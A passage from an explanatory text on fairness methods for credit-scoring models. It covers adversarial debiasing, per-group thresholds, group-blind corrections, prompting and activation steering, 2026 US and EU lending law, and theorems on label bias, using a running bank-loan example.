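Penalties also work badly when few training records include a group label. On the Adult income data, Ţifrea and colleagues found that a network could overfit the penalty, so that its predictions were fair for the few labelled people but not for others. Stopping training early prevented this but made the predictions worse. With very few group labels, MinDiff did little, if any, better than a crude method that gave the favourable outcome to a random share of people, whatever the model predicted.

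### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial training measures unfairness with a second model, called the adversary, instead of a fixed formula. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), the main model predicts the label, and the adversary predicts the person's group from the main model's score. If the adversary succeeds, the score contains information about the group. Training adjusts the main model to make its own predictions better and the adversary's worse.

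The adversary's input determines which fairness condition the method enforces:

- For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the score.
- For equalized odds, it receives the score and the true label. At the bank, the label alone already gives some information about the group, because 60% of A and 30% of B are creditworthy. The adversary benefits from the score only if the score adds to that.
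- For equal opportunity, it receives the score but trains only on people with the favourable label.

Write L_P for the main model's prediction loss and L_A for the adversary's loss. Each step moves the main model's weights in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A,

where proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. The first term improves the main model's predictions. Subtracting the projection prevents that improvement from helping the adversary as a side effect. The last term actively increases the adversary's loss, and α controls how strongly.

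Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell simulated data with a group variable r, equal to 0 or 1, and a feature u that tended to be higher when r was 1. A model trained without an adversary based its score on 0.7u + 0.7r. Deleting r would have left u as a proxy for it. When an adversary enforced demographic parity, the score became 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The model achieved parity by using group membership directly, with a negative weight on r that cancelled out the group information in u.

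They also trained a model on the Adult data, using an adversary to enforce equalized odds. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the false positive and false negative rates each became nearly equal across groups.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners the model missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Low earners it labelled as high | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

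The gap in true positive rates between men and women shrank from 8 points to 1, almost entirely because the model missed 222 more high-earning men. It found only two more of the 590 high-earning women. It predicted high incomes for more women than before, but nearly all the additional women were low earners. The headline figures, near-equal error rates and a 1.5-point drop in accuracy, don't show how the gap closed.

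Training against an adversary is also unstable. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's early runs got stuck and often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They improved the results by increasing α and shrinking the step size as training went on, but they warn that the wrong settings can quickly make training diverge. Their proof that the method produces a fair model assumes that training converges. It also assumes other conditions that they concede neural networks usually violate.

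### Separate thresholds for each group

With post-processing, the bank can keep A's threshold where it is and lower B's until the true positive rates match.

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved among the creditworthy | 306 of 360 | 84 of 120 | 102 of 120 |
| Approved among the rest | 36 of 240 | 28 of 280 | 56 of 280 |
| True positive rate | 85% | 70% | 85% |
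| False positive rate | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Approval rate | 57% | 28% | 39.5% |

The bank now satisfies equal opportunity, and overall accuracy has fallen from 84.6% to 83.6%. Nobody in A has lost a loan. But B's false positive rate has gone from 5 points below A's to 5 points above it, so the bank still violates equalized odds.

Moving group A's threshold can't fix this. Its current threshold gives a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15%, and to match group B it would need 85% and 20%. A lower threshold would approve more qualified and unqualified people, so the true positive rate would normally rise above 85% by the time the false positive rate reached 20%.

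Hardt and colleagues solve this problem by randomizing some of the decisions. Suppose a strict threshold for A would approve 270 of the creditworthy applicants and 24 of the others, and a lenient one would approve 342 and 72. The bank approves everyone above the strict threshold, rejects everyone below the lenient one, and flips a fair coin for each of the 120 people in between. On average, it approves 306 creditworthy applicants and 48 others, which is exactly 85% of the creditworthy applicants and 20% of the others.

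Compared with A's original threshold, the coin toss adds 12 bad risks and no creditworthy borrowers, and it does nothing for anyone in B. Overall accuracy falls to 82.4%. Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in tying the bank's results to the group it predicts worst, because this gives the bank a reason to collect better information about that group. That may be a good incentive, but the bank would still have to tell some applicants that they were rejected by a coin toss. Equal opportunity doesn't need a coin toss because it requires only one rate to match, which a fixed threshold for each group can achieve.

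Reject-option classification is a simpler rule that changes only decisions with scores in a chosen band around one half, such as 0.4 to 0.6. Within the band, the bank approves everyone from the disadvantaged group and rejects everyone from the favoured group. The name comes from an older technique in which a classifier makes no decision on uncertain cases.

The rule is equivalent to a threshold of 0.4 for B and 0.6 for A, and the bank can widen the band until the gap is small enough. The reasoning, as with preferential sampling, is that prejudice probably affected borderline cases most. But the rule moves both thresholds equally far, whereas the most accurate way to reach demographic parity moves the smaller group's threshold further. The rule also closes part of the gap by rejecting people in A whom the model would have approved.

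### Same score, different decision

The obvious objection to group thresholds is that they treat people differently because of their group. With thresholds of 0.58 for group A and 0.375 for group B, an applicant with a score of 0.5 gets a loan if she belongs to B but not if she belongs to A.

Defenders of separate thresholds can reply that a single threshold is unequal too. Before the bank lowered B's threshold, it rejected 30% of the creditworthy applicants in B and only 15% of those in A. Whether the lower threshold is fair depends largely on whether the same score indicates the same risk in both groups. If the loan officers marked down people in B who would have repaid, an applicant from B with a score of 0.4 may be as good a risk as one from A with a score of 0.5. Lowering B's threshold then corrects an error in the score. If the officers' records are right, the bank is approving riskier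 borrowers. Of the 46 additional people it approves in B, 28 are bad risks according to the records.

The statistics available to a post-processing method can't always show whether a correction is justified. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases to prove this. In one, the score combines a relevant feature, such as an applicant's financial history, with a proxy for the group, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score uses only income, which directly predicts repayment but differs between the groups. Group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both cases, so any method that uses only those three has to make the same correction in both. In the first case the correction removes a form of profiling, while in the second it adjusts people's scores by group even though the original score depended only on income.

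The objection to post-processing can also apply to training methods. The negative weight on group membership in Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's simulation has the same effect as a separate threshold, but fewer people will notice it because it is inside the model. Training methods can avoid explicitly treating groups differently by not giving the finished model group membership as an input, but the model then has to reduce the gap through other features.

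### Post-processing without a group label

Some newer post-processing methods don't need to know an applicant's group either. Ţifrea and colleagues' method, FRAPPÉ, adds a learned correction to the original score:

corrected score(x) = original score(x) + T(x),

where x is everything in the applicant's file. The correction T can be as simple as a linear formula. Training chooses T to keep the corrected scores close to the original ones while reducing a fairness penalty, which can be almost any penalty designed for in-processing. The penalty requires a sample with group labels, but once T is ready, the bank needs only the applicant's file.

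The method works with any model that produces a score, including random forests, which can't use penalties like MinDiff because they don't learn by gradient steps. It also works for protected attributes such as age that don't divide naturally into groups. Because the bank trains only T, it can try many settings quickly. On the Adult data, Ţifrea and colleagues needed 85 minutes to train MinDiff models across a range of trade-offs, and 12 minutes to do the equivalent with FRAPPÉ, including training the original model. Training the correction separately also helped when group labels were scarce, because the original model could learn from all the data and only the small correction depended on the labelled sample.

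OptFair's post-processing version trains an additional model to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group, then uses that estimate to adjust the person's score. For demographic parity with two groups, the adjustment is proportional to the difference between the person's probability of being in B and B's share of the population. At the bank, where B makes up 40% of applicants, someone with an estimated 40% chance of being in B gets no adjustment, while someone with a 90% chance gets a large one.

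Ţifrea and colleagues consider it undesirable to infer people's protected attributes, partly for ethical reasons and partly because errors in the inference can cause harm. But their own correction, T, still contains some of this information. T was correlated with sex in the Adult data, as expected of a correction designed to reduce a gap between the sexes. Among people of the same sex, it varied most closely with features that predict income, such as marital status and relationship. Both methods therefore use features that partly reveal a person's group instead of the group itself. As a result, they may give little help to a person in B whose file resembles those of most people in A, and may give a person in A with an unusual file help intended for B.

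### Prompts and steering

A developer might try to reduce a language model's bias by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "assess this application without regard to the applicant's sex". This instruction influences the model's output in the same way as any other text in the prompt. The developer can also ask the model to check whether a draft answer would change if the person belonged to another group.

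Adding a fairness instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort and requires no group labels. But a prompt has no λ or threshold for setting an acceptable gap, so the developer can only try a wording and measure the result. An instruction to ignore sex has the same weakness as deleting the sex column, because proxies for sex remain in the input.

Steering relies on the hypothesis that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, find such a direction by taking a difference in means. For a model that classifies hair colour, they compare two sets of images with the same label, for example blond women, who are common in the training data, and blond men, who are rare:

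r = mean activation for blond women − mean activation for blond men.

Because everyone in both sets is blond, r should mostly reflect gender. There are two ways to use such a vector. Gupta and colleagues scale r to length 1, written r̂, and project it out of each activation x:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x).

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, instead add a vector:

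x′ = x + αv.

They obtain v by comparing the model's activations for a person's record with those for a counterfactual version with the person's race changed. They choose the strength α by testing a range of values and measuring accuracy and the effect of race on the predictions.

Projecting out the gender direction removes differences between people along it, while adding a fixed vector leaves them unchanged. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and two people have activations (3, 4) and (5, 4). Projecting the direction out turns both into (0, 4). Adding −2 times the direction gives (1, 4) and (3, 4), which are as far apart as before. So if adding the same vector for everyone narrows the gap between groups, it must be because later layers respond differently to the shifted activations. Anderson and colleagues describe a more selective method for language models, FairSteer, which uses a small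 classifier to detect signs of bias in the activations and applies its vector dynamically.

Developers also have to choose which layers to intervene on. Gupta and colleagues calculate a direction for each layer, test each one on separate data, and project the best one out of every layer. They also try removing a different direction at each layer. Anderson and colleagues switch off the layers of a 12-layer model one at a time and measure how much the effect of race falls. The most important layer accounted for only 1.6% of the effect, which suggests that no single layer is responsible for the bias. They also caution that a direction may carry information about more than the protected attribute, in which case steering changes that other information too.

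Projection can also emerge from training. In another experiment, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell trained a model to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as he is to ...". The model learned a single direction to subtract from its answer. Without an adversary, this direction was almost unrelated to gender. With an adversary that predicted the gender content of the answer, the learned direction was much closer to the gender direction. The model still completed the "he" and "she" analogy correctly. For the female counterpart of "doctor", "nurse" remained the top suggestion, but "obstetrician" and "pediatrician" replaced suggestions such as "nanny" and "maid".

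### What the law allows

US credit law has traditionally recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a group. A bank risks a disparate impact claim if it leaves its model uncorrected, and a disparate treatment claim if it sets separate thresholds for A and B.

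The first risk became much smaller in 2026. Under a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on July 21, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer supports disparate-impact claims. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, objects that the rule discards a standard that had been in the regulation since 1977. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that the courts may disagree with the Bureau.

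The rule doesn't cover all lending. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unchanged. The rule mainly affects credit cards, personal loans and most car loans.

The second risk remains because separate thresholds by race or sex are differences in treatment on their face. The same CFPB rule also prohibits or restricts the use of race, sex or religion to target special purpose credit programs, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. Such programs had let lenders deliberately direct credit to disadvantaged groups. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

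Using group labels only during training is probably safer, because the finished model applies one formula to everyone, but none of the rule's main changes directly addresses this practice. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) warns that regulators will still treat neutral criteria as intentional discrimination if a lender adopts them as proxies for protected characteristics. That could be a problem for group-blind corrections like FRAPPÉ and OptFair, which work partly through features that can act as proxies. Marital status, one of the features most closely related to FRAPPÉ's correction on the Adult data, is protected in US credit law. A lender could argue that it used these features to reduce a disparity, but it is unclear whether that defence would work.

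EU law addresses the use of group data to correct bias more directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the article lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, "exceptionally process special categories of personal data" to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the provider must have safeguards for people's rights. Special categories include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age, which fall under ordinary data protection rules.

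The EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict limits of this kind in January 2026, the National Law Review reported. Apart from Article 4a and one other exception, the AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) unaffected, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The GDPR itself may change. Member states agreed on their position on a separate data law in October 2026, but the amendments were still a proposal in November, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of reports from the German news site netzpolitik.org.

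Article 4a gives a European bank a basis for using applicants' ethnic origin to test a model or train a correction, but it does not itself authorise different thresholds for different groups. EU equality directives prohibit less favourable treatment by ethnic origin or sex in services offered to the public, except for measures that compensate for disadvantage. A bank using group thresholds would have to show that they fall within that exception.

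## What has been proved about augmentation, single stages and combinations

More training examples can close a gap between groups only if a shortage of examples caused it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate this cause from two others by dividing each group's error rate into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible rule makes with the available features. If 80% of the applicants with a certain kind of file repay, the best rule approves all of them and is wrong about 20%.
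- Statistical bias is a technical term that doesn't imply unfairness. Imagine training the same kind of model on many random samples and taking a majority vote among the results. Statistical bias arises wherever that vote differs from the best rule, usually because the model is too simple to represent it.
- Variance comes from the luck of the sample. It measures how often a single trained model departs from the majority vote.

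If nine out of ten random samples produce a model that approves the applicants of whom 80% repay, the majority vote agrees with the best rule, so there is no statistical bias. The expected error is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%, of which variance accounts for 10 points and noise for 16. The noise part is below 20 points because a model that departs from the best rule is right about some of the people the best rule gets wrong.

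Averaged over everyone in a group, the three parts add up to the group's error rate. The gap between the groups is therefore

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (S_A − S_B) + (V_A − V_B)|,

where N is noise, S is statistical bias and V is variance. The formula also works for false positive and false negative rates, so it covers equalized odds. It doesn't cover demographic parity, which concerns approvals instead of errors.

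As a group's sample size n grows, its error usually falls along a curve αn^(−β) + δ. Chen and colleagues assume this shape because many kinds of model show it in practice. Suppose group B's error is 0.14 + 1.2/√n. With the bank's 400 applicants it is 20%. It would be 17% with 1,600 and about 15% with 10,000, but no sample would bring it below 14%. If group A's error levels off at 10%, the gap between the groups will approach 4 percentage points as both samples grow.

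The curve describes newly collected applicants from the same population. Duplicated records and synthetic ones interpolated between two real people aren't new applicants, so the bank can't count them in n. Augmentation can still reduce variance if it adds outside knowledge, such as the fact that changing "he" to "she" doesn't change whom a pronoun refers to. Duplicating B's records can also reduce statistical bias in B, because a simple model that can't fit both groups well will then fit B better and A worse. But augmentation doesn't reduce noise, because noise depends on what the bank knows about each applicant, and an altered copy of a file contains no new facts about anyone.

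This limitation matters because of Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1, which shows that if two groups have different levels of noise, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets additional information or has more statistical bias or variance than the best possible rule. The best rule has no statistical bias or variance, so its gap is the difference in noise, and closing that gap requires one of these changes.

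Suppose the best possible error is 10% in A and 16% in B. The bank can close the gap by making more mistakes about people in A (levelling down) or by learning something new about people in B. Chen and colleagues suggest finding the types of applicants with the widest gap and looking for a feature that would tell those applicants apart. A record of rent payments, for example, might help with people who have never had a credit card. Chen and colleagues recommend constraining or correcting the model only once there is reason to think its statistical bias is already as low as possible.

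### Which 60 applicants?

Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis, so their best possible rule is the one that best predicts the officers' records. Suppose the officers misjudged 60 of the 280 applicants in B whom they marked as not creditworthy. The true share of creditworthy applicants in B is then 180 of 400, or 45%, instead of the recorded 30%.

Another bank could have exactly the same records even though its officers judged everyone correctly. Reweighing, duplication, group swaps and interpolation use only the records, so they would produce the same training data for both banks, and that data can't be right for both. Even if the first bank knew that its officers had misjudged 60 of the 280 people, there would be about 10⁶² possible sets of 60.

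If the bank knew the number, it could correct the average by giving B's 120 creditworthy records a weight of 1.5 and the other 280 a weight of 0.786, which brings the weighted rate to 45%. Whether this helps depends on whom the officers misjudged. If the 60 resemble the 120, the extra weight on the 120 makes up for the missing cases. But if the 60 are all self-employed and the officers rejected every self-employed applicant in B, the records contain no creditworthy self-employed person from B, and reweighting can't make up for the missing cases. SMOTE and its variants fail in this case for the same reason.

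Copying every record with A and B exchanged also copies each wrong label into the other group. Both groups still end up with a recorded rate of 48%, so the gap in the data disappears, but the true rate is now 54% and the number of wrong labels has doubled from 60 to 120.

The bank needs information from outside its records to find the 60. It could ask for a second opinion on a sample of files, or check whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders.

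### When a training constraint can undo label bias

An assumption about how the labels went wrong can replace some of that information. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a simple model of such mistakes. Each group has its own best rule, and both rules approve the same share of their group and disagree with the true labels at the same rate η, spread evenly over the applicants. Group A's records are accurate. In group B, some people are missing from the records at random, at rates that can depend on whether they are creditworthy. The officers then mark a random share ν of the remaining creditworthy people as not creditworthy.

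If ν is large, most of the people in B who deserve approval have a negative label. The model with the highest accuracy on the records then rejects everyone in B. Blum and Stangl prove that training under an equal opportunity constraint can avoid this, for two reasons:

- The constraint doesn't exclude the right answer. The officers' mistakes fell at random, so the people in B who kept their creditworthy label are a fair sample of all creditworthy people in B. The best rule's true positive rate is therefore the same on the records as in reality, and it matches A's.
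- The constraint makes the wrong answer expensive. A model that rejects everyone in B now has to reject everyone in A too, which is very inaccurate if A is large.

If the only problem is wrong labels, constrained training recovers the best rule whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0,

where r is B's share of the population. With r at 40% and η at 10%, the left side is 0.80 − 0.72ν, which is positive for every possible ν. Under these assumptions, the bank could find the right rule even if its officers had mislabelled 99% of the creditworthy people in B.

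Other methods succeed less often in the same model.

| | People missing from B | Wrong labels in B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Recovers, within limits | Recovers, within limits | Recovers, within limits |
| Equalized odds constraint | Recovers, within limits | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighing B to match A's label rate | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong because the best rule approves people who were wrongly labelled negative, and those approvals count as false positives under the recorded labels. These false positives occur only in group B, so the best rule violates the constraint.

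Reweighing fails when the two kinds of bias offset each other. Suppose that 100 of 400 people in B are creditworthy, the same 25% as in A, and that the best rule makes no mistakes. Two-thirds of the 300 uncreditworthy people are missing from the records, which leaves 100, and the officers mislabel half of the creditworthy ones. The records now show 50 creditworthy people out of 200, which is again 25%, so reweighing changes nothing. But 50 of the 100 creditworthy people in B have a negative label, so approving all 100 no longer improves accuracy on the records. With one more wrong label, the most accurate model rejects everyone in B. An equal opportunity constraint prevents this because a model that rejects everyone in B would have to reject everyone in A as well.

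This is the clearest theoretical case in which a constraint during training succeeds and correcting the data isn't enough. But it depends on strong assumptions, and the loan example violates the first, because the true rates are 60% in A and 45% in B. If the best rules are wrong about 10% of the applicants they accept and 10% of those they reject in each group, their true positive rates are 93.75% in A and 87.5% in B. These rules violate equal opportunity, so constrained training can't return them. Reweighing to A's label rate also fails, because it multiplies the weight of B's creditworthy records by 3.5, when the correct figure is about 1.9.

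Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption by pointing to offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. A bank would need comparable evidence about repayment to justify the same assumption.

The officers' mistakes also have to be random. Suppose again that they rejected every self-employed applicant in B. A model that reproduces their decisions exactly has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, measured against the records. It meets the constraint but turns away 60 of the 180 people in B who would have repaid.

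Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax some of the other assumptions. They show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in the original model. They also let label noise vary from person to person, up to a limit. They prove a similar result for any data distribution, using classifiers that can decline to decide unclear cases. Still, they call these models of bias too simplistic to represent historical and social biases accurately.

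### Correcting a perfect score

The remaining theorems assume that the recorded labels are correct and concern which stage can produce the most accurate fair model. Hardt and colleagues prove that post-processing can do so if it starts from a perfect score, meaning the exact probability of a creditworthy label given everything in the file, including the applicant's group. From this score and the group alone, the bank can derive a rule that is at least as accurate as any other rule that satisfies equalized odds, including any produced by constrained training. The same is true of equal opportunity, demographic parity and any other condition that depends only on the joint statistics of decisions, labels and groups.

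The proof shows that a fair rule needs only each person's score and group, not the rest of the file. Suppose a fair rule approves 30% of the people in B who have a score of 0.4, choosing those who own a car. The bank can instead approve a random 30% of them. The score already takes car ownership into account, so each of these people has the same 40% chance of being creditworthy. The random choice therefore includes as many creditworthy people, on average, as the original choice. If the bank does this at every score in each group, the accuracy and all the error rates stay the same.

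Hardt and colleagues also give a guarantee for imperfect scores. It depends on how much the share of people above a threshold differs between the real score and the perfect one. If that difference is at most d for every threshold and every combination of group and label, correcting the real score gives an error rate within 2√2 × d of the best possible. If d is 2 percentage points, the bank's error rate is at most 5.7 points above the best possible. The bank can't measure d, because that would require the perfect score. The theorem is therefore a reason to try post-processing first, and Cruz and Hardt later tested that approach on real datasets.

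### Correcting a yes/no decision

Post-processing can fail badly when it doesn't have a good score to work with. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two features. One is the applicant's group, and the other could be whether the applicant has a steady job. The label is whether the applicant is creditworthy, and half of the applicants are. Group matches the label with probability 1 − ε, and job status matches it with probability 1 − 2ε. The two features are independent given the label.

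With ε at 0.1, a thousand applicants divide up as follows.

| | Applicants | Creditworthy | Probability of being creditworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, steady job | 370 | 360 | 0.97 |
| Group A, no steady job | 130 | 90 | 0.69 |
| Group B, steady job | 130 | 40 | 0.31 |
| Group B, no steady job | 370 | 10 | 0.03 |

A bank could approve everyone with a steady job. The true positive rate would be 80% and the false positive rate 20% in both groups, so the rule would satisfy equalized odds. It would reject 100 creditworthy applicants and approve 100 who are not creditworthy, for an error rate of 20%.

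Without a fairness condition, the most accurate rule approves everyone whose probability is above one half. It therefore approves all of A and none of B, with an error rate of only 10%. If the bank keeps only these yes/no decisions and tries to correct them afterwards, it can tell which group each person belongs to but nothing else about them. It can then only approve a random share of each group, and equalized odds requires the two shares to be equal. Since half of the applicants are creditworthy, the error rate is 50% whatever share the bank chooses.

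If the bank keeps the probabilities, it can set a threshold of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which approves exactly the people with steady jobs and brings the error rate back to 20%. The example therefore doesn't contradict the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which starts from the full score.

But the problem returns if the model is too restricted to produce a good score. Suppose the bank wants a linear model that uses only one feature. Group predicts the label better than the job does, so the trained model uses group. It gives everyone in A a score of 0.9 and everyone in B a score of 0.1. No threshold can separate people with steady jobs from people without them, so the best correction is again a lottery with an error rate of 50%. If the bank had imposed equalized odds during training, the model would have used the job instead. Woodworth and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models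 with a limit on the total size of their weights, a common way to prevent overfitting.

Removing the group variable from the data isn't a reliable remedy, because a proxy could take its place. In both versions of the example, training discards information needed for a fair decision, and post-processing cannot recover it.

### Constraining the training and then correcting the result

Training with a constraint has a different weakness, because a model can look fair on the training data by chance. This is more likely with flexible models, since training has more candidates to search for one that happens to meet the constraint. Woodworth and colleagues prove that for some families of models, the gap on new applicants grows with the number of candidates, even though the model met the constraint in training.

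Their solution combines two stages:

1. Split the data in half. On the first half, train the most accurate model whose gaps in true and false positive rates stay below a small limit.
2. On the second half, measure the model's gaps again and correct its decisions. The correction consists of four probabilities, one for approving each combination of group and original decision.

The correction needs fresh data because the model may have overfitted the first half. The correction is unlikely to overfit the second half because it sets only four numbers.

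Training comes first because it reduces the accuracy lost in the correction. Woodworth and colleagues prove that removing a gap of size α from a set of yes/no decisions adds at most α to the error rate. The original loan example shows how correcting a large gap can reduce accuracy. If the bank has only its model's decisions and wants equalized odds, the most accurate correction rejects a random sixth of the people the model approved in A and approves a random one in 36 of those it rejected in B.

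| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved among the creditworthy | 306 of 360 | 255 of 360 | 84 of 120 | 85 of 120 |
| Approved among the rest | 36 of 240 | 30 of 240 | 28 of 280 | 35 of 280 |
| True positive rate | 85% | 70.8% | 70% | 70.8% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 12.5% | 10% | 12.5% |

The error rate rises from 15.4% to 20.5%, compared with 17.6% when the bank could use scores. Fifty-one creditworthy people in A lose their loans, and one in B gains a loan. If training had already reduced the largest gap from 15 points to 3, the correction would have added at most 3 points to the error rate.

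Woodworth and colleagues' main theorem gives a guarantee for the whole procedure. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ error of the best fair model + C₁√((V + log(1/δ)) / (nP)),

gap ≤ C₂√(log(1/δ) / (nP)).

Here n is the number of training examples and P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and label. V is the VC dimension, which measures a model family's flexibility as the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. C₁ and C₂ are constants.

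The limit on the error depends on V, but the limit on the gap does not, so a more flexible model needs more data to be accurate but no more data to be fair. To keep the gap below a given size, the procedure needs at most a constant factor more data than an auditor would need just to detect a gap of that size.

The guarantee is still loose for small groups. In the loan example, the rarest combination is the 120 creditworthy people in B. Splitting the data leaves 60 of them in each half, which increases the margin of error on a measured gap in true positive rates from about 9 points to about 13.

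Constrained training can also take exponential time in the worst case, even for linear models, as Woodworth and colleagues show under a standard assumption in complexity theory. They therefore propose replacing equalized odds with a weaker condition that restricts only the correlations between score, group and label. For linear models trained to minimise squared error, the bank can get the best model under this condition by correcting the best unconstrained one. Constraining the training then has no advantage, so whether a combination is useful depends partly on the choice of fairness condition.

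Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, turned the two-step procedure into a practical algorithm. The first step uses Agarwal and colleagues' game between a learner and a player that sets penalties for unfairness. To protect privacy, they randomly recorded a false group for some people, at a known rate that the algorithm takes into account.

On the Adult income data, the two-step model had a smaller gap between men and women than the constrained model alone at every level of privacy, but it was less accurate. The two-step procedure had to divide the training data, while the constrained model trained on all of it, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the smaller training sample rather than the correction.

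### When one stage is enough

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved that the in-processing and post-processing versions of their method, OptFair, each approach the accuracy-fairness frontier as the amount of data grows. This appears to remove the need for a combination, because if either version can reach the frontier alone, adding the other can't improve on it.

For the in-processing version, the distance from the frontier depends on two things. One is how close the training game came to its equilibrium, the point at which neither player can improve its result. The other is a sampling term of roughly

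√((d log(en/d) + log(1/δ)) / n),

where d measures the flexibility of the model, n is the number of examples and e is about 2.718. For the post-processing version, the distance depends on the errors in the estimated probabilities of each label and each group, plus sampling error.

If a model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data to learn them, the errors in its scores shrink to zero and Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample no longer applies. The one-feature model in the counterexample gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which are wrong by an average of 11 percentage points, and more data won't change them. OptFair's post-processing theorem allows for such errors, but its guarantee then leaves the corrected model some distance from the frontier.

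The in-processing theorem compares the trained model with the best fair model in the same family, so the two versions approach the same frontier only if that family contains the best fair rule. The theorem also assumes that training gets close to the equilibrium, and Woodworth and colleagues' result on computation suggests that no fast algorithm can guarantee this in every case.

The amount of data matters as well. OptFair's limit on the gap after in-processing depends on the model's flexibility, a dependence that Woodworth and colleagues remove with their second step. For a linear model with about 50 weights, d is roughly 50, and the sampling term at 95% confidence is about 0.63 for a group of 400 people and 0.04 for a group of 400,000. Without the flexibility term, it would be about 0.1 for the smaller group. These are worst-case limits that must be multiplied by unknown constants, and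 real gaps are usually much smaller. But they suggest that a correction on fresh data could help most when the model is flexible and the groups are small.

The two procedures also have different frontiers, because OptFair's finished model doesn't use the applicant's group, while Woodworth and colleagues' second step does. The group-blind frontier can't be higher, because a rule with access to the group can always ignore it. OptFair may therefore give up some accuracy to avoid treating applicants differently by group, which could be worthwhile in US lending.

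Neither result includes augmentation as a stage. Zhang and colleagues tested their own two methods together and found little benefit, but their theorems don't predict how a real model with limited data will behave.

### Whether a bank can check the conditions

Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample shows that post-processing can fail, not that it usually does. In their example, group membership alone correctly predicts the label for 90% of applicants. In the original loan example, approving everyone in A and no one in B would match the records for only 64%. A model trained on those records would probably rely on other features too, so its scores would contain more of the information a correction needs, though the theorems don't quantify how much more.

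A bank also can't easily tell how far its model is from the frontier. It can estimate variance by training on repeated random samples, but noise is much harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues point out that without assumptions about the data, no estimate of noise has a guaranteed rate of convergence. Comparing two models is easier because the noise is the same for both, so the bank can work out which has less statistical bias. But it still can't tell how much room for improvement is left, or whether a second method could close a remaining gap without levelling down.

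## Controlled experiments on augmentation and balancing alone

A bank can't observe how biased its own records are, but researchers can build datasets whose bias they know. They plant a bias of a chosen strength in the training data, or balance the data exactly, then train a model and measure the bias that remains. If they change only one thing and the gap between groups widens, that change caused it.

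However, the researchers also choose the form of the bias, so these experiments can't show how common that form is in real data. *FairSelect* (2026), for example, generates artificial clinical datasets that each contain one kind of bias. One of them, used to test SMOTE, has a severe shortage of some groups. This test can show whether SMOTE repairs the shortage, but not whether a hospital's records have the same problem.

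### Balanced photographs

The best-known experiment balanced real photographs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained models to list the objects in photos of people from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and to name the activity in photos from another collection, imSitu. They then measured how much the models' answers revealed about people's gender, which the models didn't have to identify.

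To measure this, Wang and colleagues trained an "attacker", a second model that predicts whether the person in a photo is a man or a woman from the photo's labels alone. They tested it on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time. They call the attacker's accuracy leakage. With COCO's true labels, leakage was 67.7%, because some objects appear more often with one gender. Photos with plates, for example, show more women.

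A model's answers also contain mistakes, and random mistakes make gender harder to guess. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's answers, which lowered leakage to 60.5%. Leakage from the model's real answers was 70.5%. The 9.9-point difference is bias amplification, meaning information about gender that the model added.

They then removed photos until every label appeared about equally often with men and women.

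| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
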